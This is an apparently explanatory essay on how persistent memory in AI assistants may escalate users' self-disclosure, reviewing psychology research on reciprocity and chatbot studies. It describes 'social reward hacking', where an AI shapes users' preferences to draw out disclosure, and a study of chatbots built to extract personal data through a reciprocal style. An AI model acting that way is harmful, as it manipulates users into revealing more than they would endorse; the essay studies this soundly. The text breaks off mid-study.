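# Persistent memory in AI assistants and escalating self-disclosure

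## What does an assistant remember about its user, and why could that be an alignment problem?

Persistent memory is information about a user that an AI assistant keeps from one conversation and can use in later ones. The large general-purpose assistants, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, all have some form of it. If a user mentions in spring that she is vegetarian, the assistant can suggest recipes without meat in autumn, and she does not have to introduce herself again each time. A user's record is everything the memory holds about her, whether she stated it or the system inferred it.

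Self-disclosure means revealing something personal about oneself. Between people it tends to escalate, because people usually answer a confidence with one of similar intimacy, which psychologists call disclosure reciprocity. An assistant has no private life to share in return, but one with memory can bring up what a user told it earlier, as a confidant would. If that leads users to reveal more, the assistant's record of them grows partly because of its own behavior. This makes the record's growth a question for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the goals and values of the people they serve.

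### How the memory works

The word "memory" is slightly misleading, because chatting with an assistant almost never changes the parameters of the language model it runs on. These are the billions of numerical values set during the model's training. Loomba and Leong (2026) explain in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, a law firm's guide to the subject, that the application repeatedly gives the model its notes. Even within one conversation, the application resends the earlier messages, or a summary of them, with each new one. They cite the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, who compared the model alone to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories. When a reply reflects something about a user's past, it is because software put that information into the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers.

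*AgentMemBench* (Cherif, 2026), a comparison of memory systems, breaks the process into steps. The system writes something to a store after each exchange. When a new message arrives, the system reads part of the store, and the model generates a reply from the message and the retrieved text. Designs differ in what they write and how they read.

Ruth, an invented user, teaches chemistry. In March she pastes in an email and types, "Make this shorter. I missed half the staff meeting again, my left ear is useless in that hall." She wants a shorter email and mentions her ear only in passing.

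The simplest design keeps a list of short facts. If the product's settings allow it to keep health details, it might save "User has poor hearing in her left ear" from Ruth's message. The application then puts the list before her question at the start of every later conversation. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes the prompt as *p* = [*M* ‖ *q*], where *M* is the set of memories and *q* is the question, and notes that deployed assistants increasingly favour this design over the more elaborate ones that researchers had proposed. ChatGPT's first memory, launched in April 2024, was such a list. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 account of the feature's development, it saved entries only during the conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July, so it might well not have recorded Ruth's poor hearing. Lists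 also go out of date, since the entry about the trip remains after the traveller has come home.

Other systems write summaries. After a session, or on a schedule, a model condenses the conversation into a paragraph or two, and the application places that text in the next prompt. Ruth's might read, "The user is a teacher. She asked for help with an email about a missed meeting and has trouble hearing in large rooms." Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) used this method in the five-day Google DeepMind experiment reported in *Tailored to you*, regenerating a cumulative summary of each participant's sessions every night and inserting it into the next day's prompt. An older version of Claude's memory, which Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* still documents, refreshed its summary every 24 hours. ChatGPT now has a background process that draws on many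 chats at once and revises what it holds, so that "going to Singapore" becomes "went to Singapore" when the date has passed. Because a model selects what to keep, the user no longer has to give a cue, and a passing remark is much more likely to be saved. However, summaries become less faithful the more they compress, and Cherif identifies numbers and dates as the weak spots.

An assistant can also keep old conversations whole and search them. Software converts each past exchange into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that passages of similar meaning lie close together. It then converts the new message the same way and fetches the few old exchanges nearest to it. Cherif gives the example of a user who names a book in the first session and asks in the ninth which book it was. A system that holds only the latest exchanges no longer has the answer, but a search can retrieve the original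 turn, which contains the title, *Dune*. For Ruth, a request in June for a restaurant "where we can all hear each other" could bring back her March message in her own words, along with the email she had pasted in. Products combine these designs. Claude, for instance, saves separate topics as the user chats and can also search old conversations, and Anthropic has it show the search as a visible step.

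All of these designs can record more than what a user has said about herself. Loomba and Leong imagine someone with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. A system that infers too much from this request records that the user's allergy is gone, though no one said so, and the error then affects later recommendations.

### Storing, using and saying aloud

When people say an assistant "remembers" a detail about its user, they may mean that it stores the detail, uses it to shape a reply, or mentions it to the user. A system can store a detail without using it, or use it without mentioning it.

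Suppose Ruth's record contains the line about her ear and she asks for a quiz on the periodic table. The stored detail has no effect on the quiz. Next she asks for a restaurant for her father's birthday. The assistant suggests four small, quiet places and leaves out a popular, noisy brasserie without saying why, so Ruth can't tell that it used the detail. The reply might instead begin, "Since your left ear gives you trouble in noisy rooms, I left out the big brasserie." Ruth would then learn that the assistant had kept her remark from March, and she could respond.

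Real products make the same distinctions. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes an option, "Don't mention this again", that reduces later references to a detail but does not delete its source. The page also warns that the sources shown under a reply may not include every factor that shaped it. So ChatGPT can store a detail without mentioning it, and the detail can influence an answer without appearing among the sources shown.

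The line between using a detail and mentioning it is less clear than Ruth's restaurant example suggests. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, a study of how assistants with memory accumulate personal information, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) define a *mention* broadly. An assistant mentions a detail when it states it ("you have poor hearing in your left ear"), asks the user to confirm it ("is the left ear still bad?"), or takes it for granted, which linguists call presupposition. "Sit with your good ear towards the table" doesn't state that Ruth has a hearing problem, but it makes sense only if one ear is worse than the other. A list of quiet restaurants is silent use, because quiet restaurants suit anybody, but a list made up only of venues with equipment for hearing aids is a mention, even if the word "ear" never appears. An open question, such as whether she has any seating needs, is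 not a mention because it doesn't suggest a particular answer.

One of OpenAI's own demonstrations shows how naturally an assistant mentions a memory when using it. A user asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup", and the reply with memory opens by naming the camera, its housing and two models of flash. Even without that list, the advice would have revealed which camera the assistant assumed, because the right part depends on the camera. Much of the help an assistant gives doesn't require mentioning what it remembers, but some can't be given without doing so in some form.

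### Breadth and depth

Psychologists describe self-disclosure along two dimensions, which go back to the social penetration theory of Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor (1973), an account of how relationships grow closer. Breadth is how many areas of life a person discloses about. Akbulut and colleagues also count under it the level of detail within each topic and the time spent on it. Depth is how private or emotional the disclosures are. Ruth might say any of the following to an assistant, and each sentence goes deeper than the one before:

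- "I teach chemistry at the secondary school in town." The school's website says as much.
- "I sing in a choir on Thursdays, so I need something quick for dinner."
- "I think the new head is running the place badly." She would say this to a colleague, though not to every colleague.
- "I've lost most of the hearing in my left ear and I haven't told the school."
- "I'm frightened I'll have to stop teaching, and I don't know who I'd be without it."

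The last two concern the same problem, but the first of them reports a fact and the second a fear. *Alter egos alter engagement*, a 2025 study of chatbots for mental wellbeing, uses a coding scheme by Barak and Gluck-Ofri that sorts statements into information, thoughts and feelings and grades the depth of each on three levels. A person can therefore be very open about facts and closed about feelings, or the reverse.

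Breadth can also grow with no change in depth. Fifty sentences like the first two would tell a stranger Ruth's employer, her weekly timetable and roughly where she lives, although none of them felt like a confidence when she typed it. People are poor at noticing this kind of disclosure. *Personally speaking*, a 2026 study of self-disclosure to conversational assistants, found that raters agreed more readily that a statement was self-disclosure when it was intimate. A memory system may well store Ruth's choir practice as readily as her fear.

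### The alignment problem

Alignment research usually takes a person's goals as given and looks for ways to build a system that pursues them. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) objects that this treats the goals as stable and formed before the person meets the system. It argues that over a long relationship with an assistant, the interaction itself shapes what people want and how they judge what they get. How much to confide is one such preference. Ruth is still forming a view, which she had not settled when she started in March, on how much an assistant should hold about her hearing or her employer, and the assistant's replies influence it.

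Suppose the June reply mentions her ear, and she answers that it is both ears now and that she keeps putting off the doctor. The assistant stores both facts, its replies in July fit her better, and she has some reason to disclose more. Kaneko and colleagues describe a similar case from their simulations. A user mentions changing shifts, the assistant takes this for granted in a later session, and the user confirms it and adds a new detail. None of this looks like misconduct, because at every step the assistant gave a more useful answer than it could have given a stranger.

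Kirk and colleagues describe a risk they call *social reward hacking*. In AI safety, reward hacking means that a system scores well on its objective by a route its designers did not want. A standard example is a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to create more mess to clean up. In the social version, an AI uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that serve short-term rewards at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. Their examples of such rewards are longer conversations, good ratings and information disclosure. If replies that recall personal details earn better ratings and also draw out more details, training on ratings would increase both the recall and the disclosure, even if the company did not want the disclosure. Kirk and colleagues worry most about cases where neither the system nor the user intends the effect, because people can at least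 recognise an outside attacker and guard against one.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic intends its model to behave, calls a user's reliance acceptable when it is of a kind the person "would endorse on reflection". It says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to for the good it does them and not from compulsion. We could apply this test to memory by imagining that, after a year, somebody shows Ruth her whole record, together with the replies that prompted each entry. She may be glad of it because she got better advice and never had to explain her hearing twice. Or she may find that she told the assistant about her fears for her job months before she told her husband, and wish she had told him first. In both cases, convenience and the feeling of being understood kept her confiding.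 This is an alignment problem because the assistant's conduct changes what a person reveals, and what keeps her revealing it may differ from what she would approve of on reflection.

The test is hard to apply because it relies on a judgment the person has not made, and a year with the assistant may have changed the person who would make it. Kirk and colleagues concede that it is hard in practice to tell legitimate changes of preference from undue influence. The test also does not imply that less disclosure is always better. An assistant that remembered nothing would fail someone like Ruth, who is tired of explaining her ears. The worry also depends on a factual premise, that being remembered leads people to say more. If that premise is false, a large record might still be a hazard, but the assistant's recall would not be the reason it grew large.

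Data security covers only part of this, namely who can access a record and how to keep others out. Kaneko and colleagues observe that earlier privacy research largely took the record as given and studied what others could recover from it or how systems handled it. They ask instead how the record gets filled during ordinary help, with no adversary involved. Suppose Ruth's record is perfectly protected, so that no thief ever reaches it and the company honours every request to delete. It may still contain far more than she would have chosen to tell, and the assistant, which must have access to it, still draws on it whenever it advises her. Security also depends on how the record gets filled, because a thief can take only what is in it, and encryption has no effect on whether Ruth made the confession in the first place.

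## Why do people confide in those who confide in them, and do machines set this off?

In the late 1950s the psychologist Sidney Jourard studied self-disclosure with questionnaires that listed personal topics. Respondents marked how much they had revealed about each one to their mother, father and friends. People who had told someone a great deal had usually heard a great deal from that person. Jourard called this the dyadic effect, and most later researchers call it disclosure reciprocity.

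A questionnaire can't show what causes the pattern. Two people who know each other's secrets may have traded them one by one, or they may just have learned them over twenty years of friendship. To find out whether confiding in someone leads that person to confide in return, psychologists needed a theory of how strangers become close, and then experiments in which they controlled what strangers said.

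### Social penetration theory

In their 1973 theory, Altman and Taylor compared personality to an onion. The outer layers hold what anyone may know, such as a person's job and taste in films. Attitudes lie further in, and at the core are fears and feelings about oneself that few others ever hear. Two people getting to know each other start with the outer layers, cover more and more topics there, and go deeper on some of them. They move quickly at first and slow down as the layers become more private.

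At each step, both people weigh the benefits of the exchange so far against its drawbacks. If Ruth tells a colleague that staff meetings wear her out and he is kind about it, she has some reason to tell him why. If he jokes about it in front of the head, she will probably go back to small talk. Altman and Taylor called this retreat depenetration.

In this theory, reciprocity matters most early in a relationship, and strict turn-for-turn exchange should fade as the relationship matures, even as disclosures keep getting deeper. New acquaintances tend to match each other's disclosures, answering a worry with a worry, whereas an old friend can listen for a whole evening without either person feeling that the other owes them a disclosure. A well-known exception is that people sometimes tell a stranger on a train what they have never told their families, partly because they don't expect to meet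 the stranger again.

### Experiments with strangers

The meta-analysis *Self-disclosure and liking* (Collins and Miller, 1994) found evidence for three separate effects. People tend to like those who make intimate disclosures, they disclose more to those they already like, and they come to like others as a result of having disclosed to them. Together these effects could form a loop in which people who confide in each other grow closer and then confide more. The third effect is the most relevant to a listener with nothing to confess, because it does not require the listener to disclose anything in return.

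The best-known experiment, reported in *The Experimental Generation of Interpersonal Closeness* (Aron, Melinat and colleagues, 1997), tried to create closeness between strangers in 45 minutes. During a class session of a large psychology course, the researchers paired students who did not know each other and gave each pair three sets of slips. The students took turns reading a slip aloud, and both responded to each one. Every fifteen minutes the experimenter moved everyone on to a new set. For some pairs the slips became steadily more personal. An early question was whom they would most like as a dinner guest, and a late one was when they had last cried in front of someone. The other pairs got small talk, such as describing the last long walk they had taken.

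Afterwards the students rated how close they felt to their partners, in part by choosing among pictures of two circles that overlapped to different degrees. On a seven-point scale, the pairs with the personal slips averaged 4.06 and the small-talk pairs 3.25. The difference is 0.88 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology study. In two further studies that used the personal slips, closeness did not differ significantly by whether the partners disagreed about important issues, expected to like each other, or had been told that getting close was the goal.

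So the content of the conversation mattered a good deal more than how it was framed. However, both partners had to answer the slips, so the experiment tests what happens when both disclose, not whether one person's disclosure prompts another's. The personal slips also called for other friendly behaviour, which may account for some of the closeness. That closeness was also different from the closeness of old friends. The Association for Psychological Science's *Fast Tracking Intimacy* quotes the researchers' caution that the procedure probably doesn't produce loyalty, dependence or commitment.

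Sprecher, Treger and colleagues (2013), in *Taking turns*, came closer to isolating reciprocity by changing the order in which strangers talked. In some pairs, the partners took turns asking and answering questions. In others, one partner did all the disclosing while the other listened, and then they swapped roles. *Trusting strangers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study of strangers online, calls these patterns turn-taking reciprocity and extended reciprocity. Partners end up even in both patterns, but the pairs who took turns liked each other more, even after the other pairs had swapped roles. Apparently, it helped to have a disclosure returned straight away.

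People mostly type to assistants, and typing may strengthen the tendency to return a confidence. Jiang, Bazarova and Hancock proposed in *From Perception to Behavior* that people perceive a partner's first disclosures as more intimate in a text chat than face to face, and so respond with more intimate disclosures of their own.

### Four explanations of reciprocity

Suppose Daniel, who has just joined Ruth's school, tells her that he dreads parents' evenings so much that he is sick beforehand. Ruth has told nobody at work about her hearing problems, but now she tells him. Psychologists have several explanations for why she might do this, and these explanations lead to different predictions.

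Perhaps Ruth feels she owes Daniel a confidence in return. Most societies have a norm that people should return what others give them, and a confidence is a kind of gift, since Daniel took a risk by telling her. If this is her reason, we would expect her to confide in him soon and at about the same depth, even if she doesn't much like him. We would expect her to feel little obligation if the admission carried no risk for him.

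Or Daniel's admission may have made her like and trust him. She takes it as a sign that he thinks well of her, and she expects him to be careful with her secret because she now knows one of his. If so, her reply need not come at once or match his in depth, and the effect should disappear if she learns that he tells everyone about parents' evenings. The pooled results of Collins and Miller make this explanation plausible, because they support both of its steps, from disclosure to liking and from liking to disclosure. But the first step may not lead to the second. Kashian and colleagues (2017), in *Self-disclosure and liking in computer-mediated communication*, had pairs of friends or strangers disclose to each other in text chat. The conclusions people drew about why their partner had disclosed led them to like the partner more, but not to disclose in return.

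If Ruth is imitating Daniel, she need not feel indebted to him or like him. She isn't sure what sort of conversation to have with a new colleague, and he has just shown her. We would then expect her to copy his subject and manner as well as how personal he gets. She might even speak just as openly to someone else who sat down at the table, though she owes that person nothing. People should also imitate an example that comes from a machine or from a sample answer printed on a form.

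The remaining explanation is responsiveness, the sense that the listener understands, values and attends to what one has said. Aron and colleagues cite the psychologists Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver, who described intimacy as a process in which each person feels that the other understands, validates and cares for their innermost self. Suppose Ruth had first remarked that big meetings exhaust her, and Daniel had answered with his story about parents' evenings. The story would have shown her that he had listened and knew the feeling. If that is why she told him more, he could have done as well without confessing anything, by asking whether it was the noise that tired her. A confession that turned the conversation back to himself should do worse than that question.

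The possible reasons for returning a confidence are hard to separate in ordinary conversation, because a good reply often involves several of them at once. Leckfor, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Not such fast friends?*, define intimate conversation as the combination of reciprocal self-disclosure and responsiveness. The advantage of turn-taking is ambiguous for the same reason. Partners who take turns promptly meet any obligation to disclose in return, but they can also respond to what the other has just said, which a silent listener can't do.

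Researchers can use machines to distinguish between the explanations, because they can script exactly what a program says. A program's statement about itself involves no risk for the program, so it ought to create no obligation to reciprocate.

### Machines that talk about themselves

In an early test, published in 2000, Youngme Moon had a computer interview people about themselves. In some versions the computer introduced its questions with remarks about itself, for instance that its users rarely needed its full processing speed, and people disclosed more in those versions. Oh, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport*, cite the result as evidence that reciprocity extends to machines. Participants presumably didn't believe the computer was confiding in them, so either they followed the norm of reciprocity out of habit, as people do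 with other social rules when they use computers, or they imitated the tone of the interview.

In a 2020 study, Yi-Chieh Lee and colleagues tested a chatbot over a longer period. Lee (2021), in *Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change*, describes the study as part of a four-week project with three chatbots, which said a lot, a little or nothing about their supposed lives and feelings. The chatbot's disclosures led participants to disclose more deeply, and the effect lasted through the study. Participants also reported more intimacy and enjoyment. Later in the project, the chatbot introduced a mental health professional and participants could share what they had written with that person. In every group, participants disclosed just as deeply to the chatbot alone after sharing with the professional. This is the best evidence that machine disclosure can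 have a lasting effect, since most experiments in the field last only one short session.

Oh and colleagues looked at what happens from one turn to the next. They recruited 210 people to talk about their careers with a chatbot and analysed 170 of them. One group had a plain chatbot. Another had one that added brief, generic remarks such as "I've felt that too". For the third group, the software first asked about the user's main worry and then invented characters who shared it, from whom the user picked one. A computer science student anxious about finding work might get a junior researcher who had struggled to find a post. A language model then scored how deep each turn of the conversation was, and the researchers calculated a reciprocity index:

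*R* = P(user discloses deeply | chatbot has just done so) − P(user discloses deeply | chatbot has not)

For the chatbot with generic remarks, *R* was 0.425 − 0.454, or about −0.03, so users were no more likely to open up right after the chatbot had. For the tailored character, *R* was 0.620 − 0.249, or about +0.37.

The second number is weaker evidence for reciprocity than it looks, because part of it comes from the low figure of 0.249 after the tailored character's other turns. Users of the plain chatbot disclosed deeply in 0.377 of their replies. Users of the tailored character did so more often than that after a deep turn, but less often after any other turn. The character would therefore have to disclose deeply in more than about a third of its turns before its users disclosed more overall than users of the plain chatbot (0.249 + 0.371*f* = 0.377 gives *f* ≈ 0.35). Users of the generic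 chatbot disclosed deeply in 43 to 45 per cent of their replies whatever it had just said, which is also higher than the plain chatbot's figure. Generic remarks may have made the whole conversation a little more personal without any exchange from turn to turn, which is what imitation would predict. Deep turns might also cluster for a simpler reason, which is that both parties are likely to become more personal when the conversation reaches a painful subject.

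Both talkative chatbots spoke about "themselves", but only the tailored character's story was built from what the user had said a few minutes earlier, so its confessions also showed that it had registered the user's problem. Research on human counsellors fits this. *The impact of counselor self-disclosure on clients*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies, found that clients rated themselves more likely to disclose to counsellors who had disclosed something, and that disclosures showing a similarity between counsellor and client were among those with favourable effects. However, the clients were predicting their own behaviour, and people don't always do what they predict.

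### When the machine's confidences fall flat

A factory robot's self-disclosure produced the opposite of reciprocity. In *From Small Talk to Rapport*, Pineda, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had 50 people sort plastic pipe fittings for about 17 minutes beside a robot arm that sorted pipes and made small talk. With half of them, the robot made mostly neutral remarks. With the others, it drew on invented experiences, written as summaries of its past conversations. About 46 per cent of its remarks to this second group contained some disclosure, compared with 17 or 18 per cent of its remarks to the first.

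People disclosed modestly less to the open robot (−0.46 in log-odds, p = .042). They also reported having disclosed less to it and rated it lower as a teammate. Prompting had a much larger effect. Replies to the robot's prompts were far more revealing than spontaneous remarks (+1.60 in log-odds), and prompting increased disclosure especially with the open robot, which narrowed the gap.

The interviews suggest why. One participant applied the norm of fair exchange quite strictly, ignoring a question about favourite colours because the robot obviously had no favourite to offer in return. Another heard the open robot repeat what earlier workers had supposedly told it, feared "it's just gonna share what I say" with the next worker, and stopped talking about personal matters.

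The second complaint is a reason not to treat the experiment as a clean test of reciprocity. Much of what the researchers counted as the robot's self-disclosure was gossip about other people. We would also trust a human colleague less for gossiping, as the trust explanation predicts. An assistant that reminds Ruth of her own hearing problem isn't betraying anyone, although it does show her that it keeps what she tells it.

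Secondhand stories had a different effect in an experiment with an AI counsellor. Jang, Lee and Song (2026), in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, had 193 Korean students go through a scripted session with a counsellor named Cure. Some saw a photograph of a woman beside its messages, and others saw a faceless robotic device. Cure gave the same information about problems such as academic stress in one of three ways: as plain fact, as an experience someone else had told it about, or as a painful experience of its own. With the robotic picture, the students' ratings of intimacy rose from 3.25 out of 7 for the plain facts to 4.21 for the secondhand story, then fell when Cure presented the painful experience as its own. With the woman's photograph, ratings generally rose with the depth of the disclosure.

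The students did not find the deepest disclosures more inappropriate, so a sense of impropriety can't explain the fall. Jang and colleagues think that a machine that claims to feel conflicts with what people believe a machine is, and that a human face reduces the conflict. Their result needs some caution because the peak for the robotic counsellor comes from the one group in which they had discarded 21 responses as suspicious, and they had not preregistered the study. The students also replied only by pressing buttons with prewritten answers, so they could say how close they felt to Cure but could not confide in it. This may be why the secondhand stories did no harm here, since the students had told Cure no secrets that it could pass on.

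*Designing Mental Health Chatbots* (Shan, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from Delft, found a similar negative effect. Ninety-four people role-played a stressed student and rated how willing they would be to disclose. A chatbot that claimed emotions of its own produced a more negative change in willingness than one that stuck to facts or disclosed nothing, but average willingness, trust and comfort did not differ significantly. The thesis is only weak additional evidence because it describes its design inconsistently and the participants were acting.

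Several of these experiments measure whether people like the machine, which may not predict how they behave towards it. In *Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health*, Qin, Nan and colleagues (2025) pooled 25 experiments, with 4,525 participants, on health chatbots that researchers had given better social skills, including self-disclosure, empathy and replies that depended on what the user had said. Users rated these chatbots 0.45 standard deviations more favourably, but the effect on actual or intended use was 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. The pooled outcomes did not include users' own disclosure, but the result is similar to that of Kashian and colleagues, whose participants liked their text-chat partners more without disclosing more.

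In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan and colleagues (2025) counted what people disclosed to chatbots. They randomly gave participants either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to collect personal data. Some of the data-collecting chatbots asked openly, with or without offering a clear benefit, and people often found their questions irrelevant or too abrupt. Another, with a reciprocal style, obtained significantly more personal data than the ordinary chatbot, but participants considered it less risky than those that asked openly. They trusted it about as much as the ordinary chatbot and were no more likely to give it false information.

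This is worrying because people normally rely on unease to know when to stop, and the reciprocal style seems to have increased disclosure without increasing unease. The finding doesn't show which explanation of reciprocity is right, because a reciprocal manner usually includes sympathy and attention as well as an exchange of information, and any of these could have increased disclosure.

### What being remembered resembles

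When the assistant mentioned Ruth's left ear in its restaurant advice, it revealed nothing about itself, so she had no disclosure to return. Strict reciprocity can't explain why she would go on to say that both ears are now bad.

A defender of reciprocity could reply that people also repay favours, and that Ruth might tell the assistant more because it found her a quiet restaurant. This is possible, but she should then feel the same debt to an assistant that found her a good restaurant without any memory of her. Imitation is a somewhat better explanation. By speaking plainly about her ear, the assistant shows her that ears can be discussed in this conversation. That could explain why she says more about her hearing, though it gives less reason to expect her to start discussing her marriage.

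An assistant's use of memory is closer to human responsiveness than to mutual confiding. When a friend asks in June about something we mentioned in March, we feel listened to, even though the friend has confessed nothing. An assistant that mentions a remembered detail can have the same effect, particularly when the detail improves its advice. Oh and colleagues' tailored character also offers some support for this comparison, since its stories were invented but the worry in them was the user's own.

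The analogy is imperfect, because a friend's memory is also evidence of affection. People forget most of what they hear, so they must have cared a little about what they remember. Software can easily keep everything. Recall gives Ruth good evidence that the system attended to what she said, and apt use of the detail suggests understanding, but she learns very little about whether anything values her, which is the third part of responsiveness. People who keep this in mind may respond like the participant who would not trade favourite colours with a robot arm. An assistant that forgets each conversation also offers some of the safety of the stranger on the train, which is lost once it can bring up something from March in June. Being remembered could therefore make some people more guarded, even if it makes others feel understood.

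An experiment could separate responsiveness from reciprocity by varying them independently. Researchers could randomly assign people to four versions of an assistant and follow them for several weeks. The plain version never talks about itself or mentions what the user said in earlier sessions. The confiding version also shares invented experiences of its own, unrelated to the user's. The remembering version instead mentions details from earlier sessions when they are relevant to the request, and the fourth version does both. If strict reciprocity drives disclosure, people should tell the confiding assistant more than the plain one, and the remembering assistant no more than the plain one. If responsiveness drives it, people should tell the remembering assistant more than the plain one, and the confiding assistant no more than the plain one.

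The researchers would need to count answers to the assistant's questions separately, because Pineda and colleagues found that a direct prompt has a large effect of its own. They would also need to separate out further remarks about any subject the assistant has just brought up, since naming Ruth's ear may lead her to talk about it only because it is now the topic. Disclosures she volunteers about other subjects are more informative. Depth also matters, because fair exchange predicts that users will match the intimacy of what the assistant has "confided", whereas responsiveness predicts that they will disclose more when they feel better understood, which the researchers can ask them about after each session.

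Two further versions of the assistant would help show which part of being remembered matters. One would mention details where they are irrelevant, such as Ruth's ear before a quiz on the periodic table. If Ruth confides as much after that as after a relevant mention, understanding has little to do with it, and imitation is the better explanation. The other version would use what it remembers without saying so, for instance by recommending four quiet restaurants. If Ruth confides just as much in that version, she is responding to good advice, and hearing her own words again adds nothing.

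## Do people tell machines more than they tell other people?

People may feel less understood by a program because it can't care about them, but it also can't think less of them. Since the first computerised questionnaires, researchers have therefore suspected that people would admit things to a machine that they hide from one another. For decades the evidence mostly supported this. Newer experiments, in which people converse with a machine instead of filling in a form, have tended to find equal disclosure, or slightly more to humans. Much of the conflict arises because the two sets of studies covered different subjects and measured different things.

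### Computer forms

Weisband and Kiesler (1996), in *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*, pooled 39 experiments from 1969 to 1994 that compared answers given on a computer with answers given on paper or to an interviewer. People disclosed more on the computer, by 0.33 standard deviations on average, or 0.21 without six outlying studies. The difference was 0.62 compared with face-to-face interviews but only 0.20 compared with paper forms. Paper forms have no interviewer either, so most of the larger difference probably comes from removing the interviewer rather than from using a computer.

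The usual explanation is that people fear being judged. An interviewer's face and voice remind us that somebody is forming an opinion of us, so we make our answers more presentable. A screen gives no such reminders, and answers seem to "disappear" into the machine. If this is right, computers should increase disclosure most where an honest answer is embarrassing. Weisband and Kiesler found an advantage for computers of 0.35 on sensitive subjects such as mental health and crime, and 0.16 on ordinary ones.

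Weisband and Kiesler also considered whether people disclosed more to computers because they knew too little about them to see the risk. If so, the computer's advantage in eliciting disclosure should have shrunk as computers became familiar, and it did, from 0.63 in studies published up to 1982 to a significantly smaller figure in those from 1992 to 1994. But the effect was no smaller among students, who presumably knew computers better than other adults. Weisband and Kiesler also cite evidence that computer scientists disclose even more on computers than other people do, which is hard to explain by ignorance.

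Gnambs and Kaspar (2014), in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, pooled 460 results from about 125,000 people who had answered anonymous questions about drugs, sex, crime or victimisation, either on paper or on a computer. Admissions were more common on the computer by a ratio of 1.19, so if 10 per cent of people admit to something on paper, about 12 per cent admit to it on a computer. The ratio was 1.29 for sexual behaviour, while for crime and victimisation the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The difference between paper and computer grew with the sensitivity of the question, which they judged by how often teenagers in a large American survey had left the question blank.

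The effect seems to be specific to awkward admissions. A later meta-analysis, *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires*, found almost no difference between computer and paper (0.01) in people's general tendency to present themselves in a good light and their scores on personality and psychiatric scales.

### An interviewer nobody is watching

Results from forms are weak evidence about machines that hold a conversation. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues tested a machine that did in *It's Only a Computer* (2014). An animated woman on a screen asked people aloud about their sleep and moods, nodded as they answered, and sometimes expressed sympathy. The researchers told some participants that artificial intelligence controlled her, and told the others that a colleague in the next room was controlling her and could see and hear everything. They separately varied whether a person or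 a program really controlled her.

Participants who believed a program was in control reported less fear of being judged, scoring 16.5 on the questionnaire against 18.6 for those who believed the colleague was. They also did slightly less to make a good impression. Who was actually in control made no difference to either measure. One participant who had heard about the colleague complained afterwards, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

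The effect is probably smaller than the published 0.75 standard deviations, because the test statistic printed beside that figure implies about 0.39. The researchers also dropped everyone who had not believed what they were told, so the two groups were no longer strictly random. The questionnaires recorded how people felt about disclosing rather than what they disclosed. *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) says that the work later published in a journal also showed people giving more personal details to the interviewer they thought was automated.

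Even so, both groups in the experiment talked to a machine, one in private and the other with an audience. Most of us would be guarded with a stranger listening from the next room, but we might be much less guarded with a friend or a doctor we had chosen.

In the 2017 study, Lucas and colleagues tried the virtual interviewer on American soldiers just back from a year in Afghanistan. Soldiers have good reason to hide symptoms of post-traumatic stress, since the official health form goes into their military record and may affect their careers. On average, 24 soldiers reported 0.25 of three core symptoms on the official form, 0.33 on an anonymous copy and 0.79 to the virtual interviewer. A second study, with 126 serving and former soldiers, found a smaller difference between the anonymous form and the interviewer (1.05 against 1.21, p = .08). The increase was mostly among people with milder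 symptoms.

Lucas and colleagues attribute the extra disclosure to rapport, because the anonymous form offered the same protection without the sympathetic nods. However, the interviewer asked soldiers to answer aloud in their own words, which gave them more chances to mention a symptom than ticking a box. They had also all filled in the anonymous form first, so they had already had time to think about the questions. Neither study included a human interviewer, so we don't know whether participants would have told a sympathetic person as much.

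### When the machine has no advantage

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled experiments in which people dealt with either a human or an artificial partner that performed equally well. In the nine studies that measured self-disclosure, the difference was 0.025 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.16 to 0.21). A Bayesian analysis found the data about eleven times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. The confidence interval includes small effects in either direction but excludes an advantage as large as the 0.62 that Weisband and Kiesler found over face-to-face interviews.

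People in these experiments liked the machines less than they liked other people, and shared less with them in economic games. Apparently they could like a listener less and still tell it as much, which agrees with the earlier evidence that liking and disclosure are not always linked.

Other comparisons also found little difference between talking to machines and talking to people. In a 2018 experiment, Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner found that emotional disclosure did people as much good when they thought they were talking to a chatbot as when they thought they were talking to a person. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Emmelyn Croes and colleagues in which conversations with chatbots contained as much self-disclosure as conversations between people. The topics people discuss may not change much either. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists,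 and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) cites controlled comparisons in which people chose similar topics whether they were talking to a person, a humanoid robot or a voice with no body.

The psychologist Guy Laban has found that people tend to disclose more to a human than to a robot or chatbot at a first meeting. He, Gabriella Warren-Smith and two colleagues tested whether the word "human" might be enough to cause this. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes their experiment. Twenty-two adults each had two short text chats about their health, work, social life and goals. One partner was introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as "Sam", a research assistant, but both were the same chatbot with the same script.

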